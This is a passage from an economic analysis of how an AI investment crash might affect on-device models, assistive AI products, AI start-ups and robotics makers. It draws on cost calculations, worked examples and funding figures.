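A model with three billion parameters takes 1.5 gigabytes at 4 bits per parameter, compared with 6 gigabytes at 16 bits. The difference matters on a phone with 8 gigabytes of memory, which the model shares with the operating system and other apps. Stegmüller reports in *Lokales KI-Modell* that Google's Gemma 4 E2B takes up 3.11 gigabytes on the Pixel 10 phones.

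Memory also limits speed, because a simple model has to read all its parameters to produce each token:

most tokens per second = memory speed / model size

*Intelligence per Watt* (Saad-Falcon, Narayan and colleagues, 2025) gives the iPhone 16 Pro's memory speed as 60 gigabytes a second. A 1.5-gigabyte model can therefore produce at most 40 tokens a second, or about 30 words, which is much faster than people read. But many models now write long reasoning before they answer, and 2,000 tokens of reasoning would take at least 50 seconds.

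Larger models soon become too slow or do not fit at all. *Announcing Bonsai 27B* (2026) describes a 27-billion-parameter model that takes 54 gigabytes at 16 bits and 18 gigabytes in a good 4-bit version. PrismML, which develops heavily compressed models, shrank it to 3.9 gigabytes by storing nearly every parameter as plus or minus one, with shared scaling factors. At the iPhone 16 Pro's memory speed, that version could produce up to 15 tokens a second, while the 18-gigabyte version would produce only three if it fitted.

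Developers can work around the speed limit by having the model predict several tokens at once and check them in a single pass through its parameters. ケータイ Watch's *Pixel 9/10のAI処理が50％高速化、130MBのメモリー節約と電池持ちを改善するグーグル「Gemini Nano v3」新技術とは* (2026) reports that this technique made Google's phone model more than 50% faster on the Pixel 9 and saved 130 megabytes of memory.

### What it costs to run

Saad-Falcon and colleagues, at Stanford University and the cloud company Together AI, timed a 4-billion-parameter model on the iPhone 16 Pro. Reducing the model's numerical precision from 16 bits to 4 cut the average time for an answer from 93 seconds to 37, while accuracy fell from 42.5% to 38%. The phone drew 9.5 watts running the 4-bit version, so each answer used about 350 joules. At typical American prices, the electricity for a thousand answers would cost less than two cents. The phone's battery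 holds about 14 watt-hours and would run out after about 140 answers.

A person who asks a model on their phone 20 questions a day would use about 13 cents' worth of electricity a year. The usual chatbot subscription costs $20 a month, or $240 a year, but gives access to a far better model. An app maker that buys tokens would spend about $11 a year on the same person, assuming $1 per million tokens and 1,500 tokens per question. Running the model on the phone would save $44 over the phone's four-year life, but most of that saving would disappear if the phone needed $40 of extra memory.

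Running a model on the customer's device is cheap for the app maker mainly because the customer has already bought the device. Data centres use energy more efficiently, partly because they can process many people's questions at once. On one of Nvidia's data-centre chips, an 8-billion-parameter model used 6,449 joules per question when it handled questions one at a time, and 548 joules per question when it handled 64 together.

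This weakens an argument by the investment strategist Joachim Klement, whose *If this is true, the hyperscalers are toast* (2026) relies on the Stanford study to claim that small models on personal devices typically do seven times as much per watt as large models in the cloud. But the sevenfold figure compares a phone with a workstation running the same small model. When the researchers tested data-centre chips against Apple's M4 Max desktop chip, the data-centre chips did at least 1.4 times as much per watt.

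### Small models against large ones

Saad-Falcon and colleagues tested more than 20 small models on about a million questions from chats, reasoning exercises and exams. They counted an answer as a success if it was correct or, for chats, if an AI judge rated it at least as good as a large open-weight model's answer. The memory figures below are calculated with the formula above. The two rows for the 4-billion-parameter model come from a smaller set of questions.

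| Model | Machine | Memory at 4 bits | Successful answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | iPhone 16 Pro | 2 GB | 38% |
| Qwen3-4B | M4 Max desktop | 2 GB | 44.5% |
| Qwen3-14B | M4 Max desktop | 7 GB | 60% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | M4 Max desktop | 60 GB | 71% |
| Best small model for each question | Various | – | 88.7% |

GPT-OSS-120B counts as small here because it uses fewer than 20 billion of its parameters for each token. Reaching the 88.7% figure, which gets the most attention, would require knowing in advance which of the 20-odd models would answer each question best. A phone owner with a single model would get a result much closer to those at the top of the table. Progress has still been fast. The best local model of 2023 succeeded on only 23% of the questions.

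Klement concludes from the same study that small models could do 70% to 80% of the work that companies expect to run in data centres. He argues that good small models would help cause the crash, because the hyperscalers would never earn enough to cover their spending.

The work that would remain is probably the most valuable. GAIA is a set of assistant tasks that require using tools over many steps. A 30-billion-parameter model on the M4 Max solved 6% of them, and the best model that ran on that machine solved 14%. On command-line tasks, the two models tested on the same machine solved 28% and 38%. Mozilla reports that Kimi K3, a large open-weight model, and OpenAI's Sol both scored between 88 and 89 on a newer version of the command-line test. Programming agents, which eased some of Cahn's doubts about payback, do this kind of work.

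Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models of any size had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months. The gap is wider for smaller models. In Mozilla's comparison for September 2026, the best model that fitted on one server scored ten points below the leader on a broad index of ability, and the best that fitted on one graphics chip scored 23 points below. In August 2025 Epoch AI estimated that a model on a single gaming card could match the best models of six to twelve months earlier. It warned that the delay might be longer, because developers more often tune small models to particular tests.

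In *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* (2025), researchers at Nvidia argue that most agents do not need a large model, because an agent breaks a job into narrow, repetitive steps, such as reading a command or filling in a form. They say that serving a 7-billion-parameter model takes 10 to 30 times less time, energy and computing than serving one with 70 to 175 billion. They propose recording what the large model does, grouping similar requests, and training a small model on 10,000 to 100,000 examples of each kind. *Small Language Models for Agentic Systems* (2025), a survey, also recommends small models by default, with large ones for complex reasoning and judgments that affect safety.

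For three open-source agents, the Nvidia researchers estimated that small models could handle 40%, 60% and 70% of the requests. They reached these figures by assessing what each agent does, not by replacing the models and measuring the results. If a share s of the requests goes to a model that costs k times less, and all requests are equally long, the bill falls to:

new cost / old cost = (1 − s) + s / k

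If 60% of the work moves to a small model that is 20 times cheaper, the bill falls by 57%. In a simulation by Saad-Falcon and colleagues, a program that sent 80% of questions to the right model cut costs by 59% compared with sending every question to a large model.

The Nvidia researchers concede that small models may lose this advantage in practice, because it is harder to keep a specialised model's servers busy. A server that is busy 5% of the time costs 16 times as much per answer as one that is busy 80% of the time, which could cancel the saving. Errors also build up over long tasks. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time completes a 20-step task without a mistake 82% of the time, but a model that gets each step right 95% of the time does so only 36% of the time.

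### Captions, image descriptions, hearing aids and machines

Many assistive and embedded products do one narrow job, so the gap in general ability matters less to them. Live captioning is the most established example. Since 2019, Android phones have been able to caption any speech they play without sending the sound to a server. In 2015 the psychologist Morton Ann Gernsbacher reviewed more than 100 studies and found that captions improved people's understanding and memory of videos. Most of that evidence concerns accurate captions, however, and automatic ones can invent speech, which a deaf reader may have no way to notice. Allison Koenecke and colleagues found in 2024 that about 1% of Whisper's transcriptions contained whole phrases that nobody had said. This happened more often when speakers paused a lot, as many people with the language disorder aphasia do.

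Blind people can use AI to describe photographs and their surroundings. Be My Eyes, an app that connects blind people with sighted volunteers, added an AI assistant based on OpenAI's GPT-4 in 2023. In a study published in 2024, Ricardo Gonzalez and colleagues asked 16 blind and partially sighted people to record their use of an AI description app for two weeks. The participants found uses for it but rated their satisfaction at only 2.76 out of 5. Models have improved a great deal since then, though the study suggests that people may use these apps without trusting them. Google has also put a version of Gemini Nano in its Android screen reader, so some phones can describe images offline.

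The evidence for hearing aids is stronger. Peter Udo Diehl and colleagues reported in 2023 that a neural network they had developed, running on a laptop, removed background noise so well that hearing-aid users understood speech as well as people with normal hearing. In 2024 Phonak began selling a hearing aid with a separate chip for a noise-removing network. A network that runs on a hearing aid's battery has to be far smaller than any chatbot.

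Fault detection can use even smaller models. MLPerf Tiny, an industry benchmark for very cheap chips, includes a 270-kilobyte model that detects faults in toy cars from their sound. Given one recording of a healthy car and one of a faulty car, a model that meets the benchmark's standard would pick out the faulty one about 85% of the time. The US Department of Energy has estimated that predicting faults saves 8% to 12% compared with servicing machines on a fixed schedule, though that figure covers methods far older than today's AI. The American manufacturers that became less productive at first after adopting AI were mostly using software of this kind, so buying a detector does not guarantee a quick gain in productivity.

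Mozilla describes another embedded use, in which East African farmers point a phone at a cassava leaf and get a diagnosis without a phone signal. In a 2020 study, one such app, PlantVillage Nuru, correctly recognised diseases and pests from single leaves 65% of the time, compared with 40% to 58% for agricultural advisers and 18% to 31% for farmers. Checking six leaves per plant raised the app's accuracy to at least 74%.

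### How much these products owe to the boom

Most of these products improved during the boom, which suggests it did not starve them of money that a crash might release. Smith notes that organisations had been able to transcribe their notes automatically for years, but did so on a large scale only when excitement about AI prompted them. OpenAI made Whisper, and Be My Eyes built its assistant on an OpenAI model. If OpenAI failed or raised its prices, blind users of that assistant would lose out before any laid-off engineer had built a replacement.

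Small models also depend on large ones for training data. The Nvidia researchers cite DeepSeek, which trained models of 1.5 billion to 8 billion parameters on answers from its much larger R1. Existing open-weight models could still be used this way after a crash, so small models might keep improving for several years. Progress would slow once training on the available large models had produced most of its gains.

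Hearing aids and fault detectors are less exposed to a crash, because engineers can train their networks on recordings of speech or machines without a large language model. Memory prices rose sharply during the boom and would probably fall if a crash cut orders for data centres. Cheaper parts could help the makers of these devices, and could let a phone maker fit a larger model without raising its prices.

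Assistive tools have a harder time finding paying users than Stout's examples suggest. About 43 million people worldwide are blind, and many have low incomes. Mozilla points out that the Māori language has almost no commercial market, which is why a New Zealand broadcaster is building speech models for it. Hearing aids have a far larger market, but the World Health Organization estimates that more than 80% of the people who would benefit from them do not use them. Much of the demand depends on public policy. Britain's National Health Service supplies hearing aids free, while traditional Medicare, the US public insurance for older people, does not cover them. A recession after a crash would squeeze the public budgets that pay for hearing aids.

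Phone makers spread the cost of captions and image descriptions over hundreds of millions of customers. They could still cut accessibility teams after a crash, but European Union law has required new phones, computers and e-readers to be accessible to disabled people since June 2025. That requirement would remain even if investors stopped funding AI.

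## The case that small AI companies would be hit first

Cahn, who thinks a year's data centres need about $1.7 trillion of revenue to pay off, also expects a crash to hurt AI start-ups badly. In November 2026 Cahn compared them with software start-ups in 2022, when rising interest rates ended an earlier funding boom. Software companies laid off staff until their income covered their costs, and many survived. Cahn writes that most AI companies have few employees and spend almost all their money on graphics chips, so they "cannot hunker down and wait for capital markets to improve". They would have to go bankrupt or accept a down round, a sale of new shares at a lower price than in the previous round.

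These invented accounts show the difference for two companies with the same revenue and the same loss:

| Per month | Software company | AI company |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $120,000 | $120,000 |
| Computing | $24,000 | $140,000 |
| Staff | $156,000 | $40,000 |
| Result | −$60,000 | −$60,000 |
| Result after laying off 40% of staff | +$2,400 | −$44,000 |

If the AI company dismissed everyone, it would still lose $20,000 a month.

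Cahn gives no figures for how start-ups divide their spending, and the description fits companies that train models or generate video better than it fits a dictation app. Companies can also cut some computing easily, by stopping the training of new models within days or limiting their heaviest users. If serving a company's customers really costs $140,000 and they pay $120,000, the company charges too little, and more investment would only postpone the problem.

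In 2024 Cahn was more optimistic about start-ups, arguing that falling prices for computing would help them and that investors would bear most of the harm. Both arguments can be right if funding dries up months before computing gets cheap. Cahn still expects applications to do well eventually, citing companies such as the recruitment tool Juicebox, whose results improve whenever it adopts a newer model. In *AI in 2026*, he had also forecast that users would adopt AI faster while data centres fell behind schedule. His firm, Sequoia, can buy young companies' shares more cheaply after a fall.

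### Where the venture money went

Venture funding in 2026 was enormous, but a few companies got most of it. KPMG (2026), the accounting firm, counted $560.4 billion worldwide in the first half, compared with a record $750.9 billion in all of 2021. In the first quarter, according to KPMG, four American companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, took $188.6 billion of the $330.9 billion total. In the second quarter, the ten largest deals took $105 billion of $227.4 billion. The total fell again in the third quarter, to $170.9 billion, according to Financial News' *AI megadeals drive venture capital to $170.9bn in third quarter* (2026).

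Most of the drop in funding between the first and second quarters came from the largest companies. Without the four companies, first-quarter funding was about $142 billion. Without the ten largest deals, second-quarter funding was about $122 billion, which is 14% lower, while total funding fell 31%.

Figures by stage show the same imbalance. Digital Applied (2026), a business blog that draws on the start-up database Crunchbase, puts late-stage funding in the first quarter at $246.6 billion, three times the level of a year earlier. Early-stage funding, which most small application makers would seek, grew by 41%. Dina (2026) reports that rounds of $100 million or more took 87.5% of American venture funding in the first half. If KPMG's American total of about $412 billion is divided the same way, roughly $52 billion is left for all smaller rounds combined. That is still a lot of money, but fewer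 companies are sharing it. Dominguez (2026) reports that the global number of deals fell 23% in the first nine months, and that AI took 82.7% of American deal value over the same period.

Prices for start-up shares look fragile too. The investor Nnamdi Iregbulem, cited by Dominguez, estimated that new seed rounds, the first outside money most start-ups raise, valued companies at ten times the worth of the median existing seed company. Only 4% of seed companies reach the next stage each quarter. After the last boom, many companies never regained their old valuations. Dina reports that shares in firms that last raised money in 2021 now sell privately for 59.1% less than their last price.

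A down round hurts existing shareholders even when it saves the company. Suppose investors paid $20 million for 20% of a start-up, valuing it at $100 million. A year later it needs another $20 million, and new investors value the existing business at only $30 million. They would get 40% of the company ($20 million out of $50 million). The founders' stake would shrink from 80% to 48%, and the first investors' stake from 20% to 12%, worth $6 million. Cahn recalls that people talked about down rounds in 2022 but rarely did them, and he doubts that many investors would step in this time.

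One reason small AI companies could be hit first is that many venture funds spent their whole budgets in 2026, according to Cahn. The pension funds and endowments that supply the money have also waited years for payouts, and may not give more. KPMG noted a recovery in venture fundraising during the first half, but mostly at the largest funds, which tend to make investments too big for a small application maker. Anthropic's share sale could help, because its early backers now own shares they can eventually sell, and some of that money could go into new funds.

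### Funding since October

AlleyWatch's *The October 2026 US Venture Capital Funding Report* (2026) put American start-up funding for the month at $20.83 billion, 25% below September but 71% above October 2025. Rounds of $100 million or more made up 68% of the total. Smaller rounds raised about $6.7 billion, compared with a monthly average of about $8.6 billion in the first half of the year on KPMG's and Dina's figures, though these sources may count deals differently.

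Startup funding appears to have weakened in November. AlleyWatch's *The Weekly Notable Startup Funding Report* (2026) listed 33 deals worth $4.3 billion for the week to 24 October. For the week to 21 November, when AI shares fell sharply, it listed 23 deals worth $1.1 billion. The lists include only selected deals, so one or two large rounds could explain much of the gap.

Neither set of totals separates applications from infrastructure. *10 Cool Companies That Raised Funding In October 2026* (Whiting, 2026) gives the clearest account of October funding by type. AI development, infrastructure and security still attracted most of the money, and the largest round on the list, $750 million, went to Modal Labs, an AI infrastructure provider. Makers of business applications such as Pigment and Avante also raised money. Lenders have become wary of neoclouds, and Dominguez reports that CoreWeave's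 bonds yield 15%, but there is little sign yet that money leaving infrastructure is going into applications.

### One company's monthly accounts

Suppose 2,000 doctors pay $60 a month for a dictation app. For each doctor, the company spends $12 a month on an AI lab's model and $8 on servers, payment fees and support. Its eight employees cost $100,000 a month, and it has $240,000 in the bank. Then the lab doubles its prices. The last two columns show two possible responses. In one, the company raises its own price to $72 and a tenth of the doctors leave. In the other, it switches to an open-weight model that costs a fifth of the lab's old price, in line with Ornn's estimate, and hires an engineer to run and check it.

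| Per month | Before | Lab doubles its price | App raises its price | App switches model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 2,000 | 2,000 | 1,800 | 2,000 |
| Revenue | $120,000 | $120,000 | $129,600 | $120,000 |
| Model | $24,000 | $48,000 | $43,200 | $4,800 |
| Servers, fees and support | $16,000 | $16,000 | $14,400 | $16,000 |
| Staff | $100,000 | $100,000 | $100,000 | $112,500 |
| Result | −$20,000 | −$44,000 | −$28,000 | −$13,300 |
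| Months until the cash runs out | 12 | 5.5 | 8.6 | 18 |

If the company does nothing, the price rise cuts its remaining time from twelve months to five and a half. It would ordinarily raise money before the twelve months were up, but in a funding drought it might not find an investor in the time left.

The price rise that an app needs to protect its profit per customer is:

app's price rise = model's share of revenue × supplier's price rise

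The dictation app spends 20% of its revenue on the model, so it needs to raise its own price by 20% when the lab doubles its price. A coding tool that spends 80% of its revenue on models would need to raise its price by 80%, which many customers would refuse to pay. Cursor, a coding tool that resells other companies' models, faced this problem in June 2025, even though there had been no crash. It replaced a fixed number of monthly requests with credits tied to the model makers' prices, and apologised weeks later when customers received unexpected bills.

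Suppliers can also cut off access. In the same month, Anthropic cut most of its direct supply of Claude models to the coding tool Windsurf with less than five days' notice, after reports that OpenAI planned to buy Windsurf. A lab short of computing capacity would have reason to serve its largest committed customers first.

### Would suppliers raise their prices?

OpenAI looks like the supplier most likely to raise its prices. It spends about two dollars for each dollar it earns, and TechRadar's *The AI bubble could burst without killing ChatGPT* cites a Financial Times report that the company expects almost $280 billion of negative free cash flow through 2030. To close the current gap through price increases alone, OpenAI would have to roughly double its prices and keep every customer.

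But a lab can lose money mainly on things other than the answers it sells. The Chinese lab DeepSeek published unusually detailed figures in March 2025. Over one day, renting the chips that ran its models would have cost $87,072 at $2 an hour each. At the list price of its R1 model, that day's tokens would have brought in $562,027, a margin of 85%. DeepSeek's actual revenue was much lower, because many people used the service free or at a discount. If the chips had rented for $3.28 an hour, the margin at the list price would still have been 75%.

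Investors discussed a similar adjusted margin of 85% for Anthropic in October 2026, while PitchBook's 44% estimate includes more costs. If answering a paid request costs much less than its price, a lab that lost its investors would do better to cut research and free use than to drive away customers who cover their own costs. Application makers would then keep their prices but wait longer for better models, and would lose the free improvements that Cahn sees at Juicebox.

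Token prices fell in November 2026, while AI shares were tumbling. EconoTimes' *Paid AI Model Use Climbed 79% as Average Prices Fell in November* (2026) reports that the average price of a token fell 39% in a month, and that total spending grew 8%, compared with 40% in October. Part of the price fall may come from customers moving to cheaper models. If half of all tokens come from a model that costs $10 per million and half from one that costs $2, the average is $6. If the expensive model's share then drops to a fifth, the average falls 40% to $3.60, even though neither price has changed.

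A lab can charge less when its customers can easily switch models. Before the price rise, moving to an open-weight model would have left the dictation company only $6,700 a month better off, perhaps too little to risk worse medical notes. After the lab doubles its price, switching would leave the company $30,700 a month better off. A lab that needed cash could raise prices most safely on its best models, which have few substitutes. Makers of coding agents and other products that need those models therefore face the greatest risk.

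### Would bankruptcies make computing cheap?

A bankruptcy creates no new chips, so it lowers rents only if the failed company's customers have disappeared or a new owner buys the chips so cheaply that it can profit while charging less. The failure of a lab would matter more. Zitron estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic have promised at least $150 billion to CoreWeave, IREN, Nebius and other neoclouds, on top of their contracts with the biggest cloud companies. If either lab stopped paying, the neoclouds would have to find new customers for those chips.

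Cryptocurrency miners produced two gluts of this kind. They used graphics cards to earn Ethereum and stopped buying them when its price collapsed in 2018. Retailers had too many cards, and Nvidia's sales of gaming chips in the quarter ending January 2019 were 45% lower than a year before. In September 2022 Ethereum changed its software so that it no longer needed miners. The miners sold their used cards into a market that was already falling as pandemic demand faded. Nvidia's gaming sales dropped from $3.6 billion in the quarter ending April 2022 to $1.6 billion in the quarter ending that October.

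After the 2018 cryptocurrency crash, gamers could buy graphics cards cheaply, and so could CoreWeave, then a small company. Its founders had started by mining Ethereum, and they moved into renting out cards for other work. A start-up with cash could do something similar after an AI crash, but the equipment would be harder to house. A gaming card fits in a home computer, whereas Nvidia usually sells its AI chips to data centres in servers of eight. One H100 server can draw about ten kilowatts, roughly what eight American homes use on average. Most small companies would therefore benefit only if cloud companies lowered their rents.

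AI has already had one mild glut. H100 chips rented for as much as $8 an hour in 2023 but about $2 in late 2024, as new supply arrived while the boom continued. By autumn 2026 rents were back to around $3. In the week to 28 November, according to EconoTimes, rents for the newer B200 rose 4.7% to $9.52 an hour, while rents for the even newer B300 fell 5.7% to $10.85. A one-week fall for one chip is not a glut, so although share prices had crashed by the end of November, computing had not become cheap.

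Cheaper chips would also help the dictation company less than more expensive tokens would hurt it. If rent makes up two-thirds of the price of its open-weight model, halving chip rents would cut its $4,800 monthly bill by $1,600. If the lab doubled its price, the company would pay $24,000 more a month. The company therefore gains more from being able to leave the lab than from any later fall in rents. But for a company that runs its own large model on rented chips, halving the rent might decide whether it survives.

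The two changes would probably also come in the wrong order for small AI companies. A lab can change its prices in an afternoon, but bankruptcy cases take longer, and owners often keep their machines running in the meantime. The bitcoin miner Core Scientific spent 13 months in bankruptcy from December 2022 and kept mining throughout.

### What customers would cut

Business spending on AI was slowing before most of the fall in share prices. Dominguez cites Ramp's September figures, which show more businesses paying for AI while spending per business levels off. Slower growth would hurt start-ups whose investors expect sales to double or triple.

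A doctor who saves an hour a week has good reason to keep paying $60 a month, even in a recession. Companies that sell to other start-ups are more exposed, because their customers also depend on venture capital. If 40% of an app's revenue came from such firms and a quarter of them closed, the app would lose 10% of its revenue. If the dictation company lost a tenth of its doctors, its monthly revenue would fall by $12,000 but its costs by only $4,000, so its monthly loss would grow from $20,000 to $28,000.

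### Competition from the large platforms

In *Everyone's Worried AI Will Kill Everything. The Giants Are Waiting*, Hernandez (2026) expects Apple, Google and Microsoft to absorb AI into their own products, as Apple and Google took over the smartphone market from Palm and BlackBerry. The new version of Apple's assistant Siri already runs on Google's Gemini. Hernandez thinks people will stop talking about even OpenAI and Anthropic within two or three years, because only giant corporations can afford the computing. Eleven days after the essay appeared, Anthropic raised $81 billion from the public, which weakens that part of the forecast.

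The smartphone comparison also leaves out what happened to small developers. The iPhone destroyed BlackBerry's business, but its App Store opened a market for hundreds of thousands of small firms. Those firms still depended on Apple, which controlled the platform. In 2002, Apple had copied many of the features of Watson, a small developer's program, into its own Sherlock search tool. Mac developers still call such copying "sherlocking".

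Medical dictation shows how it can happen with AI. Microsoft bought the speech-recognition company Nuance for nearly $20 billion in 2022 and now sells an assistant that writes up doctors' appointments. In August 2025 Epic, whose software holds patient records for many American hospitals, announced its own note-writing tool. A hospital that already uses Epic needs no extra login or new contract, and Epic can charge little for the tool because it earns its money from other products. A crash would strengthen that advantage, since an independent company would need investors' money to match Epic's low price, while Epic could use its profits.

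Some founders would be glad to sell. Dina (2026), in *AI startups drive Europe's best funding quarter in four years*, reports that AI start-ups had bought 195 other start-ups by early October 2026. Dominguez mentions an AI start-up whose annual revenue grew from about $100,000 to $7 million in a year before a major lab bought it. But many buyers pay with their own shares or with venture money, and a crash would leave them short of both. The remaining buyers could demand low prices. Cahn's example of such a buyer is Bending Spoons, an Italian company that buys struggling apps. It bought the note-taking app Evernote and in 2023 dismissed most of Evernote's staff and raised the app's prices, though users kept the product.

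### Which small companies are best placed

The number of new customers the dictation company needs to break even depends on how much each one pays beyond the cost of serving them. At the old model price, each doctor contributes $40 a month towards wages, so the company needs 500 more doctors. After the lab doubles its price, each doctor contributes $28 and the company needs almost 1,600 more. After switching to an open-weight model, it needs about 270. A firm that already breaks even can wait for rivals to fail and then hire their engineers.

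Products that run on the customer's own device are even safer, because no supplier can raise the price of running the model. The most exposed companies have little revenue, charge customers a flat fee, and pay one lab for a top model. A company that raised money at last year's peak valuation may also have to raise its next round at a much lower one, even if its sales are growing.

A company can test in advance whether its model is replaceable. The dictation company could keep several hundred consultations with notes that doctors have checked, run each new open-weight model on them, and count the errors that would matter to a patient. It would then know within days whether it could leave its supplier. Switching is harder for a company that has tuned a lab's closed model to its customers' needs. It cannot download the tuned version, so if the lab failed or withdrew the model, the company would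 have to tune another one from scratch.

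## Whether robotics would gain or lose

Robot makers depend less on AI labs than dictation app makers do, but they need more money at the start because they have to build a machine before it can earn anything. Some sell specialized machines to paying customers, such as a robot that scans warehouse shelves. Others still rely mainly on investors while they develop humanoids, roughly human-shaped robots that might one day do almost any job. A crash would probably affect these two groups very differently.

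### From camera image to movement

Older factory robots repeat movements that an engineer has programmed. Many newer robots use a vision-language-action model, which takes a camera image and a written instruction and produces the movements to carry it out. Google DeepMind's RT-2, from 2023, is an early example. The company started with a model trained on pictures and text from the web, then trained it to predict each next movement in recordings of robot arms that people had steered through kitchen tasks.

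A language model can only write tokens, so the engineers turned movements into numbers from 0 to 255. If a gripper can move up to 5 centimetres forwards or backwards at a time, 0 means 5 centimetres back, 255 means 5 centimetres forward, and 179 means about 2 centimetres forward. Eight such numbers describe where the arm moves, how it turns, how far the gripper closes and whether the task is finished. The arm moves, the camera takes a new picture, and the model writes eight more numbers. This cycle repeats one to five times a second. Newer models, such as π0 from the start-up Physical Intelligence, plan up to 50 small movements at once, which makes the motion smoother.

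The web training lets a robot follow instructions that never appeared in its recordings. When someone asked RT-2 to pick up the extinct animal, it picked up a toy dinosaur. In unfamiliar situations it succeeded 62% of the time, compared with 32% for an earlier Google model that had learned mostly from robot recordings.

Robot makers get this general knowledge almost free from the AI boom. OpenVLA, a robot model that university researchers and others released in 2024, uses Meta's open-weight Llama 2. Training it on robot data took about 21,500 chip-hours, which would have cost about $43,000 at $2 an hour, while Meta had spent about 184,000 chip-hours training Llama 2. A small robotics company therefore has little to gain from cheaper chips, but it would lose a good deal if companies like Meta stopped giving models away.

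The boom also paid for better simulators, which let engineers train thousands of virtual robots at once on a graphics chip. In 2021 Nikita Rudin and colleagues used this method to teach a four-legged robot to walk on flat ground in under four minutes. Simulation works less well for handling objects, because it is hard to reproduce how cloth folds or how a wet glass slips. Wang Xingxing, the founder of the Chinese robot maker Unitree, said in October 2026 that large models could plan and navigate but could not yet deal with what happens after physical contact.

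### Why robot data is scarce

Chatbots learned from text that people had already written, but nobody has kept a comparable record of how hands grip and push things. *Investors have put nearly $12 billion into humanoid robots this year* (Lichtenberg, 2026) cites the roboticist Ken Goldberg, who calls this shortfall a "100,000-year data gap", because a person would need that long to read all the text used to train a large language model.

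Recording 100,000 years of robot data would take 876 million hours. Paying people $20 an hour to steer the robots for that long would cost about $17.5 billion. That is roughly one and a half times what investors put into humanoid start-ups in the first eleven months of 2026, and it excludes the cost of the robots. Goldberg points out that each person would also produce only eight hours of data in an eight-hour day.

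The comparison is rough, because nobody knows how much data a capable robot needs. Physical Intelligence trained π0 on about 10,000 hours of robot recordings, a little over one year of continuous work. Its next model, π0.5, could tidy kitchens and bedrooms in homes that were not in its training data, although only about 400 hours of that data came from mobile robots in homes. If such results continue, the gap may be much smaller than Goldberg's figure suggests.

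Car makers collect driving data from cars they have already sold, but humanoid robot makers have few customers, so they pay for data directly. Oana Jinga of the British company Dexory told Lichtenberg that humanoid makers were building "robot gyms" and giving people goggles and gloves that record their movements. A supply industry is growing around this work, and one supplier, Humyn Labs, raised $47 million in November (Dotson, 2026, *Humyn Labs raises $47M*). A crash would free up engineers and chips, but they would not reduce the hours of recording needed.

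### The money and the Chinese warning

F-Prime's *State of Robotics 2026* (2026), from a venture capital firm that invests in robotics, divides the funding of American, European and Israeli companies by type:

| Venture funding | 2021 | 2023 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-driving vehicles | $9.6 billion | $1.5 billion | $0.9 billion |
| Robots for one industry | $6.9 billion | $6.0 billion | $11.9 billion |
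| Humanoids and general robot models | $0.1 billion | $0.3 billion | $6.1 billion |
| Sensors and other components | $2.2 billion | $0.7 billion | $1.5 billion |
| Total | $18.9 billion | $8.5 billion | $20.4 billion |

The fall in venture funding after 2021 is the closest precedent for a crash. Rising interest rates cut venture funding overall by more than half. Funding for robotics as a whole fell by 55%, but funding for robots built for one industry fell by only 13%. Most of the growth in funding for these specialised robots since then has come from defence, which received $6.3 billion in 2025, about six times as much as in 2023.

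Robotics funding jumped again in 2026. *Robotics Funding Is Set to Nearly Triple in 2026 to $60.7 Billion* (Faisal, 2026) reports that F-Prime counted $50.7 billion by the end of September. Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving car company, raised $16 billion of that in one round, and about four-fifths of the year's money went into rounds of at least $100 million. Totals vary with the definition of a robotics company. For 2025, PitchBook's *Q4 2025 Robotics & Physical AI VC Trends* counts $27.6 billion, a third more than F-Prime's first estimate.

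Makers of humanoid robots reached high valuations with little revenue. The American company Figure was worth $39 billion in 2025, according to F-Prime's *State of Robotics H1 2025* (2025). Investors valued the British company Humanoid at $1.35 billion in July 2026, according to SiliconANGLE's *Humanoid raises $152M at $1.35B valuation to bring human-like robots into factories* (2026).

China's planning agency had already warned of a bubble in humanoid robots. On 27 November 2025 its spokeswoman, Li Chao, said the country had more than 150 companies making them, over half of them start-ups or firms from other industries. According to Xinhua's *China to promote sound, orderly development of embodied intelligence industry* (2025), Li feared a glut of near-identical products that would leave less room for research. Bloomberg's *China warns of bubble risks in booming humanoid robots arena* (2025)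 compares the rush with China's earlier overspending on bike-sharing and semiconductors, which wiped out many smaller firms.

Investors mostly ignored the warning. Unitree sold shares in Shanghai in August 2026 at a price that valued the company at 219 times its annual profit. The shares opened more than seven times higher, at about 1,600 times profit, or about eight times Cisco's multiple at its peak in 2000.

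Some of the revenue behind such prices came from the state. Local governments set up centres where robots collect training data, and could provide 80% to 90% of the initial investment, according to The Straits Times' *China slows humanoid robot IPO rush as hype outruns reality* (2026). The centres bought robots, and the makers' reported sales supported their next valuations. One source close to investors estimated that some companies would lose 60% to 70% of their value without this revenue. This resembles circular financing, except that the money comes from local government instead of a supplier.

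### Which robots are at work

Factories installed more than 600,000 industrial robots in 2025, 11% more than the year before, and about 5 million are now in use. These figures come from the International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*, which expects annual installations to reach 806,000 in 2029. China accounted for 59% of the 2025 total.

Outside factories, companies sold almost 250,000 professional service robots in 2025, according to the federation's release in LiveNews.co.nz's *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* (2026). Nearly half were for moving goods, followed by hospitality and cleaning robots. Companies also sold 8,400 surgical robots, 57% more than a year earlier, and 34.2 million household robots. The service figures come from a sample of 238 suppliers, so the true totals are higher.

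Only about 7,000 full-size humanoids were sold that year, and many needed a person to steer them remotely. Sales have grown fast since then. HumanoidMegaHub, a site that tracks the industry, cites an estimate by Counterpoint Research of more than 38,000 humanoids of all sizes in the first nine months of 2026. Theme parks, shops and public venues drove most of the recent growth.

Few humanoids do factory work. In the first three quarters of 2025, research and education brought in 73.6% of Unitree's humanoid revenue, while manufacturing, inspection and similar uses brought in 2.64%, or about $2.2 million. The figures are from Unitree's listing documents, as reported in 潮涌AI's *具身机器人，凛冬将至* (2026) on the Chinese business site Huxiu.

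Companies are piloting humanoid robots in factories and warehouses. F-Prime reports that a Figure robot loaded more than 90,000 parts at a BMW plant in 1,250 hours, or one part every 50 seconds. Agility Robotics' humanoid, Digit, has moved more than 100,000 totes (plastic storage boxes) at a warehouse in Georgia run by the logistics company GXO. That took about 17 months, or about 200 totes a day, which one person could move in a shift.

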